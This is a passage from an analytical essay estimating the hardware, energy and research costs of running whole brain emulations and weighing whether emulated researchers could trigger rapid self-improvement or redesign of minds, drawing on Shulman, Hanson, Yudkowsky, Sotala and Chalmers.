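| Links between chips, 1.4-fold every two years | 31 | 22 |

The second row is the most relevant, because memory size determines the number of chips. It may still be optimistic, since the price of top machines may not have stayed the same. Better emulation software could shorten all these times.

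An owner might pay more to emulate an exceptional person. At $8,000 an hour, 2,000 hours of work would cost $16 million a year, and a few executives and investors earn more than that. Such people could be worth emulating first, but the market for them would be very small.

Reducing an emulation's cost to an engineer's wage would not be enough to produce explosive growth. At $25,000 a chip, the 20,000 chips for one emulation cost $500 million. Even if the emulation does the work of five people, the chips cost $100 million per worker, about 6,700 times Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000. Closing that gap would take 16 years on the trend for calculation and 28 years on the trend for memory size.

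### How many emulations could the world's chips run?

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI found that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that is enough for about 2,000 emulations if the chips are used for nothing else, or 20 emulations on one percent of the chips.

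Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run 10 million virtual researchers, or roughly one per H100-equivalent, if the software were as efficient as the brain. Brain emulations would need more computing power per researcher, and almost all of the extra would go to copying biological detail.

The largest AI data centre in June 2025 had computing power equivalent to 300,000 H100s, enough to run a small team of 15 emulations. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the trend held, the largest site at the end of 2026 could run about 85 emulations.

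The supply of chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than it was. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and reports that it tripled in 2025. It also reports that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

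H100-equivalents measure capacity for calculation, so they are only a rough guide for work that depends on memory. A new Epoch index that also counts memory and links between chips suggests that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for calculation grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for emulations may also have grown faster than the number of H100-equivalents, although Epoch designed the index for AI models.

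If total capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world would have enough chips for a million emulations by about mid-2033. But a larger supply doesn't by itself make each emulation cheaper, and the chips also need power.

### Energy

The 15 million H100-equivalents in The Decoder's report draw more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. An emulation running on 20,000 of them would use about 13 megawatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $1,300 an hour, more than six times the engineer's wage. So even if the chips were free, an emulation running at human speed would cost more than the engineer. A million emulations would need nearly four times as much electricity as the world now generates.

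Chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. This implies that computing capacity per watt rises by about 43 percent a year. If an emulation's power use fell in proportion, it would take about 19 years to drop from 13 megawatts to 13 kilowatts.

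Slower emulations might save energy by running on reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and waste less energy the more slowly they work. Hanson suggested that large, slow bodies could run much cooler with such computers. Where power is scarce, reversible computers would make many slow copies a better choice than a few fast ones.

### Emulated chip designers

Emulated engineers could speed up these trends, but not at first. Until running costs fall a long way, a chip company would get far more design work for its money by hiring people. All the AI chips in the world could together run only about 2,000 emulated engineers, fewer than a single large chip company employs. Human engineers, or other kinds of AI, would have to make most of the early improvements.

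Once emulations cost less than people, chip design would be a good use for them, because it involves long sequences of decisions that benefit from speed. Suppose a new generation of chips takes three years, two for design and one for manufacturing and testing. Designers working at five times human speed would cut the design stage to about five months and the whole cycle to 1.4 years. Infinitely fast designers would cut the cycle only to one year, so the rate of progress could at most triple unless each generation also brought larger gains. In practice, the design stage would shrink less, because engineers spend much of it waiting for computers to simulate and check their circuits, and faster engineers would not speed up those simulations.

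Emulated designers could find large savings in chips made specifically for emulation. Today's AI chips devote much of their area to multiplying matrices, an operation that brain models barely use. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons, calculate mainly when a signal arrives. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 1,300 of these systems would have as many synapses as a human brain, although their simple neurons might leave out details that matter. Sandberg and Bostrom thought cheap special-purpose hardware could improve performance by several orders of magnitude if brain models could run on it.

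Better chip designs still have to be manufactured. Epoch AI reports that the total computing capacity of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by 65 percent, while the average chip became only about 20 percent more powerful. Most of the growth therefore came from making more chips, which requires factories, equipment and materials. The third-quarter shipments, equivalent to two million H100s, would be enough for 100 emulations.

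Very high speeds would also require much smaller computers. At a million times human speed, each step of the brain model would last a tenth of a nanosecond, and light travels 3 centimetres in that time. Even a signal with the average delay of 76 steps could travel at most about 2.3 metres before it had to arrive. A cluster of 20,000 chips fills a large hall, so Hanson's fastest emulations would need a computer that fits the same capacity into a small fraction of that space without overheating.

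## Could emulated researchers keep making emulations cheaper to run?

If hardware alone improved, an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour would take one to three decades to become as cheap as an engineer. Better emulation software would shorten that time. Once emulations cost less than people, they could write that software themselves, and each saving would let the same machines run more researchers. Whether the savings then speed up or gradually shrink depends mostly on how quickly new ones get harder to find.

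### Three possible paths

In Shulman's 2008 equation, ds/dt = h·e(s), accumulated research s grows with the hardware base h and the emulation efficiency e. Shulman left the function e(s) open. A simple choice is to let efficiency rise as a power of accumulated research:

e = e₀·(s/s₀)^λ,

where s₀ and e₀ are the starting values and λ is the research returns exponent. If λ is 1, doubling all the research ever done on emulation doubles the number of emulations that each machine can run. If λ is 0.5, it raises that number by 41 percent, and if λ is 1.5, it nearly triples it.

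Let T = s₀/(h·e₀). This is the time the starting staff would need to match all earlier research if the staff never grew. Putting the power law into Shulman's equation and dividing by s gives the growth rate of research:

(ds/dt)/s = (1/T)·(s/s₀)^(λ−1).

As s grows, this rate falls if λ is below 1, stays the same if λ is 1, and rises if λ is above 1. Solving the equation gives the amount of research after any time t.

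| λ | Research after time t | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | s₀·(1 + (1−λ)·t/T)^(1/(1−λ)) | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Exactly 1 | s₀·exp(t/T) | Research doubles every 0.69·T |
| Above 1 | s₀·(1 − (λ−1)·t/T)^(−1/(λ−1)) | Each doubling is quicker, and s becomes infinite at t = T/(λ−1) |

The power law must fail before that date, because nothing real can become infinite. Either the savings will run out or something other than a shortage of researchers will slow the work.

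Suppose people have put 10,000 researcher-years into emulation software when the loop starts. A million emulated researchers would match that in a hundredth of a year, so T is 3.65 days. With λ = 1, research and efficiency both double about every 2.5 days. Two thousand emulated researchers, about as many as all the world's AI chips could run at the end of 2026, would need five years to do the same amount of work, and each doubling would take about 3.5 years. The next table shows how long each group would need to raise efficiency tenfold and a hundredfold.

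| λ | Tenfold, 1 million researchers | Hundredfold, 1 million | Tenfold, 2,000 researchers | Hundredfold, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 days | 2 years | 90 years | 990 years |
| 1 | 8 days | 17 days | 12 years | 23 years |
| 1.5 | 4 days | 6 days | 5 years | 8 years |

### Does a large hardware base cause an explosion?

Shulman thought that steady doubling would need a different function e(s) for each size of hardware base. With much less hardware, self-improvement would become very slow. With ten times more, there would be "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

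This is wrong under the power law, because h affects only T. Ten times as much hardware makes every stage ten times as fast, but it can't turn slowing growth into steady growth or steady growth into runaway growth. If λ is 1, research doubles steadily on any amount of hardware. Shulman's statement does hold for doubling at a particular pace, such as once a year, because a larger staff would then need savings that are harder to find.

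He reasoned that each improvement adds few researchers on a small hardware base, so diminishing returns may cancel the gain, while on a large base it adds many. A 1 percent saving does give 20 more researchers to an owner with 2,000 and 10,000 more to an owner with a million. But both staffs grow by 1 percent and so work 1 percent faster, and the next saving takes the same number of researcher-years for both.

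His practical conclusion holds up better than his reasoning. With λ = 0.5, the feedback loop slows from the first day, but a million researchers still cut the cost of running an emulation to a tenth in 66 days, which an outside observer would probably call an explosion.

Shulman also had reason to expect plenty of hardware. He assumed that a government could give a project much of the country's server capacity, enough for "many millions of copies". That is far more than 2,000, but the 2,000 figure is for emulations that cost $40,000 an hour, and the loop starts only when they cost about as much as engineers. At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation that costs $200 an hour uses 100 chips, so the same chips would run 400,000 emulations. If all of them worked on emulation software and λ were 1, efficiency would double in about six days, or in 21 months with 1 percent of the chips.

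### Human researchers and growing hardware

Adding human engineers to the model gives Shulman's claim about hardware more support. If H people also work on the software, research grows at the rate

ds/dt = H + h·e(s).

Better software increases the number of emulated researchers but not the number of human ones. If emulations make up a fraction φ of researchers, 1 percent more accumulated research speeds up research by φ·λ percent, so growth accelerates only while φ·λ is above 1. With λ = 1.5, this requires emulations to make up more than two thirds of researchers.

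With 5,000 human engineers and the same 10,000 researcher-years of earlier work, a million emulations would pass the two-thirds mark at once. Two thousand emulations would start by doing 29 percent of the research, and growth would slow for about two years, until savings had raised their number to 10,000. If the hardware could run only 20 emulations, people would do nearly all the work and would take roughly 75 years to reach the same point. The amount of hardware therefore strongly affects when the loop takes hold, although λ still determines what happens afterwards.

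Shulman held h fixed, but over several years new chips would matter a great deal, above all when λ is below 1. In that case, if hardware grows at a constant rate, efficiency growth doesn't fade but eventually settles at λ/(1−λ) times that rate. With λ = 0.5 and hardware growing 2.6-fold a year, efficiency eventually grows 2.6-fold a year too, and the number of researchers grows almost sevenfold. This lasts only as long as hardware keeps growing. When λ is 1, any steady hardware growth makes efficiency growth accelerate.

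### Many researchers at once

Shulman's equation treats a million researchers working for a year as equal to one researcher working for a million years. But real researchers repeat one another's work and wait for one another's results. Economists usually allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power p below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses p = 3/4 for technology in general. With that value, going from 2,000 researchers to a million would speed up research 106-fold instead of 500-fold.

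This penalty can also change which of the three paths the loop follows, because it applies to every researcher that a saving adds. Research now grows as s^(p·λ), so a runaway requires p·λ > 1. With p = 3/4, λ must exceed 4/3. Copies of a single person would probably have a lower p than a mixed staff, since they tend to think of the same things.

Running fewer emulations at higher speed avoids part of the penalty. With p = 3/4, 400 researchers at five times human speed do about 1.5 times as much useful work as 2,000 at human speed. The advantage is larger if p is lower.

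Hanson later argued that the returns to extra researchers diminish even more steeply. Where people have measured it, he wrote, progress rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. That means p = 0.5, which would make a staff of a million only 22 times as productive as one of 2,000, and a runaway would need λ above 2. He was writing about research on other kinds of AI, but the reasoning applies equally to research on emulation.

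He also argued that twice as many researchers may write twice as many papers without finding twice as much that is useful. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, he added, countries that spend heavily on research should grow much faster than others, but studies find little sign of this. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because a country that does little research can use what others discover.

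Hanson also observed that most innovation happens outside formal research. This could help efforts to make emulations cheaper to run as much as it hurts them. Firms that run thousands of emulated accountants would learn which shortcuts those accountants can tolerate, and such knowledge would grow with the number of emulations working across the economy.

### Easy savings, then hard ones

Treating λ as constant is a simplification. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected the first project to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily, but further gains to "quickly get hard to find". He thought a few key insights would bring large savings, but most of the progress would come from many small ones. In the model, his view implies that λ starts high and then drops.

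Suppose λ is 1.5 until efficiency has risen a hundredfold, and 0.25 from then on. A million researchers would reach that point in less than six days, and the same hardware would then run 100 million of them. The next doubling of efficiency would take a week, the one after that two months, the third 15 months and the fourth ten years. So progress could accelerate at first and still almost stop within two years, even with hundreds of millions of researchers.

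The size of the easy savings would depend on how wasteful the first emulation is. Hanson's several orders of magnitude start from a first version with far more detail than it needs, whereas the estimate of 20,000 chips for one emulation already includes some of the obvious savings. The $40,000 price therefore already reflects part of Hanson's reduction, and human engineers must cut it a further 200-fold, through hardware and software together, before emulated engineers are worth hiring at human speed.

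In a comment in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Shulman made a modest guess about the savings left by then: the first project's copies might find "another order of magnitude of efficiency or so", which would take an emulation from $200 an hour to $20. He expected more progress mainly because a few thousand human engineers, many of them less able than the people a project would choose to copy, would still be making substantial gains when emulations became affordable. That makes a sudden stop at that moment unlikely, but it is no reason to expect the savings to continue for long once a staff hundreds of times larger starts looking for them.

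### Estimates borrowed from AI research

Nobody can measure λ for emulations yet, but several economists have estimated a similar number for AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff and gets 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This figure includes the penalty for parallel work, so it corresponds to p·λ, and the threshold for a runaway is again 1. Other published estimates have central values from about 0.8 to 4. Most of them measure the cost of training a model, not of running it, and all come from years of rapid growth in computing power, which may explain some of the progress, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. Progress has since sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how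 well the company's models predict text before their final training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, calculates that the models' prediction error on a fixed sample of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Higher returns to research are one possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests another, that two years of ordinary human research produced results all at once, just when OpenAI had spare computing power to use them.

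These numbers may not apply to emulations. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains in AI are removing duplicated text from the training data and choosing a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both improve training, whereas an emulation comes from a scan, and its engineers have to preserve the scanned mind. AI researchers can also throw away a design and start again. Their experiments are often small. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that extra AI labour has already about doubled the pace of AI research without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments. Emulation research could run short of computing power much sooner, since a single test subject might occupy 20,000 chips.

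In Tadepalli's model, a runaway also requires AI to take over a growing share of research tasks quickly enough, because otherwise the tasks left to people hold back the rest. Emulations would have an advantage here, since an emulated researcher could do nearly all of the original researcher's tasks from the first day, except laboratory work that needs hands.

### Where the savings could come from

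Memory largely determines how many chips an emulation needs, so a shortcut that reduces only the calculations may not reduce the number of chips. The simplest shortcut is to use simpler neuron models. A model that divides a neuron into hundreds of electrical segments takes about 100 times as much calculation as one that treats it as a single point. Engineers could feed the same signals to both models, adjust the simple one until its output matched, and repeat this for every type of cell. But synapses take up more than 99 percent of the memory, so simpler neurons would mainly let an emulation run faster. That would still lower the price of an hour of subjective time.

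Pruning an emulation, or deleting its weakest synapses, saves computer memory and calculation. AI engineers often prune artificial neural networks and then adjust the remaining connections to repair the damage. People can lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, so moment-to-moment thought probably tolerates some pruning. Memories and skills may tolerate less, since a synapse that does little on most days could be part of something the person seldom needs to remember or do.

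Storing each synapse more compactly would also lower the cost, but only to a limited extent. A full description takes about 100 bits, most of which record where the synapse is and which neurons it connects. If engineers could reduce that to 10 bits, all 170 trillion synapses would fit in about 210 terabytes, or 2,700 chips. Even at one bit each, which could hardly record both a connection and its strength, the synapses would fill about 270 chips, costing $540 an hour at 2026 prices. Compression alone would therefore not make an emulation at human speed as cheap as a $200-an-hour engineer.

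Larger savings would require replacing the brain's wiring with something smaller. In distillation, engineers train a small neural network to give the same responses as a large one. They could do this with a whole emulation, or with one brain region at a time, keeping the connections between regions. The small network would not need to store every synapse.

A small network distilled from a whole mind would lack any memory that never came up during training. It would learn how the person responds, but not necessarily how the person learns, which depends on the update rules. Recording a subjective year of the full emulation's behaviour for training would take 73 days at five times human speed and cost about $70 million at 2026 prices.

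By the strict standard, a distilled mind would be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation. This may not matter for a day of routine work, but it matters more in research, where much of a colleague's value lies in half-forgotten experience and the ability to learn from failure.

Pruning and distillation need little understanding of how a network works. Engineers already use both on artificial networks whose inner workings they can't explain, by trying a change and keeping it if the network still performs well. This supports Hanson's view that savings in computation can come without much insight, provided engineers can tell whether an emulated person still works properly. It counts against Yudkowsky's objection that anyone able to make savings this large must understand minds well enough to upgrade them.

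### Testing takes subjective time

Checking an emulated person is harder than checking an ordinary program. Even two runs of the same emulation would soon diverge, so testers couldn't compare a cheaper version with the full one thought by thought. They would have to run many copies of each and see whether the cheaper copies reasoned worse, forgot more or became unhappy.

Some faults would show up quickly. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, so a bad neuron model might produce confused speech in the first minute. Testers could also run thousands of short trials at once, starting from saved states in which the emulation is tired, angry or in the middle of a calculation.

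Errors in the update rules would take longer to find. Lasting changes in the strength of synapses take minutes to hours, and new connections form and disappear over days to weeks. Small chemical changes can disturb these processes in living people. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and lack of sleep prevents the brain from consolidating them properly. A shortcut with a similar effect could produce an emulation that passes every test on its first day but can't remember a project a month later.

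A test that covers a subjective year takes 73 days at five times human speed, however many researchers are working on the project. If each round of savings builds on the one before and needs a test of that length, a project can complete at most five rounds a year. If each round doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 32-fold a year. In Shulman's model, a million researchers could double efficiency every 2.5 days, but if they had to run these tests, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

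They could avoid some of this by testing many shortcuts at once, but the tests would use hardware that the researchers need. Running 1,000 tests at once, each lasting a year, would occupy half the machines of an owner who can run 2,000 emulations. Before emulations become cheap, each test would cost about $70 million, the same as a year of examples for distillation, so human engineers could afford few of them.

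Shortcuts that pass testing individually could also cause large losses when combined. A change that makes an emulated researcher 1 percent less productive is nearly impossible to detect, because researchers' output varies from month to month. Fifty such changes together would reduce output by about 40 percent. Careful testers would therefore have to repeat the long trials on the combination.

Failed tests would also harm someone. Yudkowsky called this kind of trial and error "a completely unethical process". Hanson replied that he saw nothing obviously unethical in trying shortcuts on a willing emulation, or on oneself. If projects need consent, they might get it more easily for an hour-long trial than for a year-long one that could end in mental illness.

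A project in a hurry could release its shortcuts after shorter tests. If the first project has a mind that works for a day, it can sell millions of one-day copies without knowing how that mind would fare after a year. Faster emulations would later shorten the long tests too. Short tests are least adequate for the emulated researchers who would have to find the next round of savings, because they spend months or years on one problem.

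## Could emulated brains be redesigned to think better?

Emulations that need less computation let the same machines run more researchers, but each researcher is no more able than the original person. Changes to the emulated brain could raise that ability. If q is an average researcher's output relative to the original person's, the output of the whole staff is proportional to h × e × q. Making every researcher 10 percent better therefore helps at least as much as running 10 percent more copies, and helps more if copies repeat one another's work. For example, if output grows with the 3/4 power of the number of researchers, an owner would need 13.5 percent more copies to match a 10 percent gain in ability.

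The possible changes differ greatly in how much engineers would have to understand first. The table starts with the least demanding.

| Change | What engineers must know |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of many varied copies | How to recognise good work |
| Simulated drugs | What the drug does to cells |
| Adjusting settings, such as receptor numbers | Which settings affect which abilities |
| Adding neurons or regions | How new parts connect and learn |
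| Linking or merging minds | How each brain encodes what it knows |
| Rebuilding the architecture | How the whole brain produces thought |

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the advantages of digital minds over people into better hardware, self-improvement, closer cooperation and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Many of these advantages, such as speed and copying, require no redesign. To improve itself, a mind must understand its own structure well enough to know which changes make sense. Sotala expects this to be harder for emulations than for AI designed to be easy to modify.

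### Saved states and exact repeats

A surgeon who alters a living brain can't fully undo the change or find out what the same patient would have done without it. Engineers could do both with an emulation. They could save its complete state, make a change, and go back to the saved state if the result was bad. They could also run the saved state twice with the same inputs and random numbers, changing one setting in the second run. The runs would otherwise be identical, so any difference between them would come from that change.

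Brains amplify small differences, so runs with and without a change would soon diverge whether the change was good or bad. Exact repeats would therefore be most useful for effects that appear within seconds. For slower effects, testers would need many copies, though fewer than the number of patients in a drug trial. To detect an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation, a trial on different people typically needs about 1,600 in each group. If copies of one person varied a third as much as different people do, about 175 in each group would be enough.

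Researchers could also record every neuron in an emulation at once, which nobody can do in a living human brain. If each neuron fired twice a second and each signal took five bytes to store, recording a subjective hour would take about 3 petabytes. Researchers would rarely need to keep the full recording, because they could save the starting state and the inputs and run the hour again.

Restoring an emulation to a saved state erases everything it has learned since. Engineers could instead reverse only the change, but an emulation that had spent a year on a simulated stimulant would keep the memories and habits it formed that year.

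### Choosing among varied copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says the human brain looks "a whole lot like spaghetti code". Spaghetti code is so tangled that a change in one place may break something far away. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and Salamon argues that engineers could do the same, using the kind of trial and selection that Shulman proposed for superorganisms.

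Most random changes to a working brain would do harm. If their effects follow a bell curve, the copy that scores best in a test can be expected to change its output by

m + r·z·σ,

where m is the average effect of a change, σ is the standard deviation of the effects, z is how many standard deviations the best of the group stands above its average, and r is the correlation between test scores and real output. Suppose m is −2 percent, σ is 2 percent and r is 0.5. With 1,000 copies, z is about 3.2 and the winner produces 1.2 percent more than the original. With a million copies, z is only 4.9 and the gain is 2.9 percent. A thousand times as many trials little more than doubles the gain.

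Repeating the process would help more. Twenty rounds with 1,000 copies each would raise output by 28 percent. If the emulations ran at five times human speed and each test lasted a subjective year, this would take four years. Tests lasting a subjective month would allow 60 rounds a year, enough to double output, if useful changes kept turning up and a month was long enough to expose the harmful ones. Each month-long round would cost about $5.8 billion at 2026 prices, and $146 million once a subjective hour costs $200.

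### Drugs and settings

The simulated drugs that Shulman and Alexander imagined could be more precise than real ones, with an exact dose and an effect that stops at once. Sotala adds that an emulation could also mimic the effects of genetic engineering. The person who started the online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* suggests that engineers could set the number of receptors on each cell to values that never occur in nature, and so decide what the emulation finds pleasant or painful. In this view, emulations would be so easy to improve that they would soon stop being emulations of people.

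Engineers could change any setting in an emulated brain, but they would still have to find out which ones to change. If a brain has 3,000 kinds of cell with ten settings each, they could try changing all 30,000 settings one at a time. But two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together, and there are about 450 million pairs of settings to check.

An emulation that leaves out biological detail to save money might lack the settings that engineers would later need to change. For example, a drug that blocks a receptor has nothing to act on in a model without receptors, so engineers would have to work out separately how the drug changes the firing of neurons.

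Changes to motivation add another danger, because the altered mind may no longer want anyone to repair it. In Sotala's example, an emulation relieves its distress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. A saved copy from before the change would help only if someone else could decide when to restore it.

### Why hasn't evolution already done this?

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) propose testing any human enhancement by asking why, if it would be beneficial, people have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed since our ancestors' time, evolution had no way to produce the enhancement, or evolution favoured something other than what we want.

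The human brain evolved under limits on energy and size that do not apply to an emulation. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. An emulation's owner must still pay for hardware and electricity.

Evolution also could not connect two brains by a data line or restore a brain to its state from the day before. It works in small steps, and Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that each step has to help an animal or its near descendants survive and breed, no matter how useful it might be a thousand generations later.

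Our ancestors needed to notice predators more than they needed to study a page for hours. Bostrom and colleagues argue that evolution has not selected much for mathematics or reading, so fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve both. Such changes could be worthwhile even if they weakened smell, navigation or the detection of movement, because an emulated programmer could do without more of these abilities than a person could.

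They are more cautious about stimulants that reduce the need for sleep. Sleep does more than save energy, and its other functions are poorly understood. An emulation that never slept would do more work on the same hardware, but it might lose any benefits sleep has for memory.

This test counts most heavily against the simplest changes. Mutations have altered the amounts of receptors and enzymes many times, so altering them again should help only where conditions or aims are different now. For example, COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, has two common forms that differ by one amino acid, and this difference measurably affects how people think. Because both forms are common, neither is likely to be better overall, but an employer who cares only about one type of work might still prefer one of them.

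### Larger brains and new regions

Bostrom and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability in people. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than the mean would therefore score about 6 IQ points higher on average. Sotala cites similar links among rats and between species.

Adding neurons to an adult emulation might not have the same effect, because people with large brains grew up with them. The new neurons would start without any learned connections and might disturb the old ones. Connecting them would be easier in software, where a connection is only an entry in a table, than in living tissue, where a surgeon would have to weave new cells into a tangle of long fibres. But someone would still have to decide which entries to make, or leave it to the update rules over years of subjective learning. The extra hardware would be a smaller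 obstacle. Ten percent more neurons, with the usual number of synapses each, would need about 2,000 more chips and raise the hourly cost from $40,000 to $44,000.

Engineers might instead add a region for a new kind of task. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue cup as blue in yellow or red light, a codic cortex would see two differently written programs that calculate the same sequence as the same thing. Nobody knows how to build one. But Hanson observed in 1994 that evolution mostly kept old brain systems and added new modules around them, so adding a region seems more promising than rebuilding an old one.

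### Linking and merging minds

Sotala and the AI researcher Harri Valpola have considered "mind coalescence", in which separate minds join into one. Two people talking exchange about 40 bits of information a second. The two halves of a brain exchange far more, through about 200 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, the two halves begin to act partly on their own. Sotala and Valpola suggest that the opposite operation, joining minds, might begin with an "exocortex", an implant that gradually takes over the work of a living person's cortex. Emulations could skip this stage, because their brains would already be in computers.

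A fast link is useful only if the brain can interpret the signals it receives. Cochlear implants give some reason to think it could learn to. They stimulate the hearing nerve through about twenty electrodes, and most adults who lost their hearing late in life learn to understand speech with them, usually within months. An emulation might learn to use a database or a calculator in the same way. Linking it to another mind is harder, since each brain encodes what it knows in its own way, and a pattern that means "grandmother" in one may mean nothing in the other.

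Recent copies of the same emulation would be much easier to merge, because they shared a code until they were copied. AI engineers sometimes average the connection strengths of several neural networks that started from the same trained network, and the result often keeps skills from each. If this worked for emulations, 1,000 copies could each study a different problem for a day, and the merged mind would gain almost three years of experience in that day. Short-lived copies would no longer lose what they had learned. Merging would also greatly weaken Hanson's objection to superorganisms, that copies in different jobs may have no easy way to combine their knowledge. But brains also grow and remove connections as they learn, and nobody has tried merging anything like them.

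### Would cheaper emulations lead to better ones?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about how much engineers could achieve without a theory of thought. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky compared the problem to emulating a whole bird, which people might manage without understanding how the bird works. He thought it was a much stronger claim that they could also make the emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding it. He argued that anyone who could make a human mind that much more efficient could also upgrade it.

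Yudkowsky listed the difficulty of modifying a brain "without superhuman intelligence" among the usual drawbacks of emulation. But he objected to Hanson's scenario because it combined huge savings with unchanged minds.

Hanson answered that the savings would only remove excess detail, but he expected people to try larger changes later by reorganising emulated minds. He thought there would be a vast range of possibilities to discover, and that people would find the easy ones first. His experience in AI research led him to expect the rest "to be very hard to crack".

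Yudkowsky's inference fails when engineers reduce computation only by removing detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of the electrical activity within neurons takes 10²² operations a second, and a model of single spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸. If the first emulation used the detailed model and engineers then found that the simpler one worked, they would need 10,000 times less computation. They would have learned that the extra detail doesn't matter, but not how the neurons produce an idea.

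His inference works better when engineers replace a brain region with a short program that does the same job. To write that program, they would have to know what the region does, and they could then probably write one that does it better. If they instead trained a small network to imitate the region, they wouldn't need to know what it does, and they would learn much less.

The tests needed to make emulations much cheaper also give Yudkowsky's view some support, because a test that can detect slightly worse reasoning can also detect slightly better reasoning. A project that had made emulations a thousand times cheaper would therefore already have what it needs to look for upgrades by trial and error. However, its engineers would have no better mind to compare their changes with, so they would have to judge the emulation's finished work. When they simplify a neuron, by contrast, they can compare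 its output with the original's every millisecond.

Shulman thought that sheer effort might overcome this. He asked Hanson to imagine researchers who study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies that run a thousand times faster than people and have working emulations to experiment on. He asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI in a month. Fitting a century into eight hours requires a speed-up of about 110,000 times, while a cluster of 20,000 current chips might reach five times, so the century of study would take 20 years.

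Experiments would be expensive at first too. The contributor who expects emulations to be easy to improve imagines running billions of very cheap experiments. A billion experiments of one subjective second each would cost about $2.2 billion at 2026 prices, or $56 million once a subjective hour costs $200. Experiments on a small piece of cortex would cost far less but would reveal little about how the whole brain reasons.

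Redesigning software can make it much faster. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a speedup of about 1,000 times, and better algorithms for about 43,000 times. But the problem was precisely defined, and programmers could check at once whether a new algorithm solved it. Good research has no precise definition, and its value may take years to appear.

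### Can people extend emulation beyond the human level?

One step in the argument for an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers (2010) presents it in *The Singularity*, is that human-level AI will soon lead to AI above that level. He thinks this follows if people reach human level by an "extendible method", meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because parents have no easy way to improve the process to have more intelligent children.

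Past a certain point, a more accurate emulation is only a closer copy of the same person. Chalmers therefore concludes that emulation, like reproduction, will not by itself produce minds more intelligent than ours. It could still speed up the search for another method, because emulated researchers could work fast or in large groups and learn much from studying emulated brains. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, so by his standard a thousand fast copies of an ordinary engineer would be no more intelligent than the original, although they could greatly increase output.

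Chalmers finds it possible but not very plausible that humans are at a local maximum, where no easy path leads to a more intelligent mind. The evolutionary argument gives some reason to believe this about small biological changes, which evolution has had time to try, but not about links between minds or much larger brains.

Even if upgrades are possible, they may not lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next mind. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, capability doubles in just over seven generations. But if the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, all the generations together add only 21 percent.

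Salamon and Shulman think emulation would be a passing stage even if nobody could redesign a brain. If human researchers can design a general AI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so emulations would remain the most capable minds only if such research stopped. Redesign could also end the stage, because edited brains "can become inhuman fast", as Salamon puts it. *The Age of Em* assumes that only a limited set of changes is useful in the early period. This conflicts less with Salamon's view than it might seem to, because Hanson expects that period to last only a year or so, in which the fastest emulations could live through centuries.

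### Altered personality

Engineers could accidentally change someone's character. Some of these failures would at least be obvious. In 1994, Hanson expected most early emulations to go mad or attempt suicide if engineers got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong.

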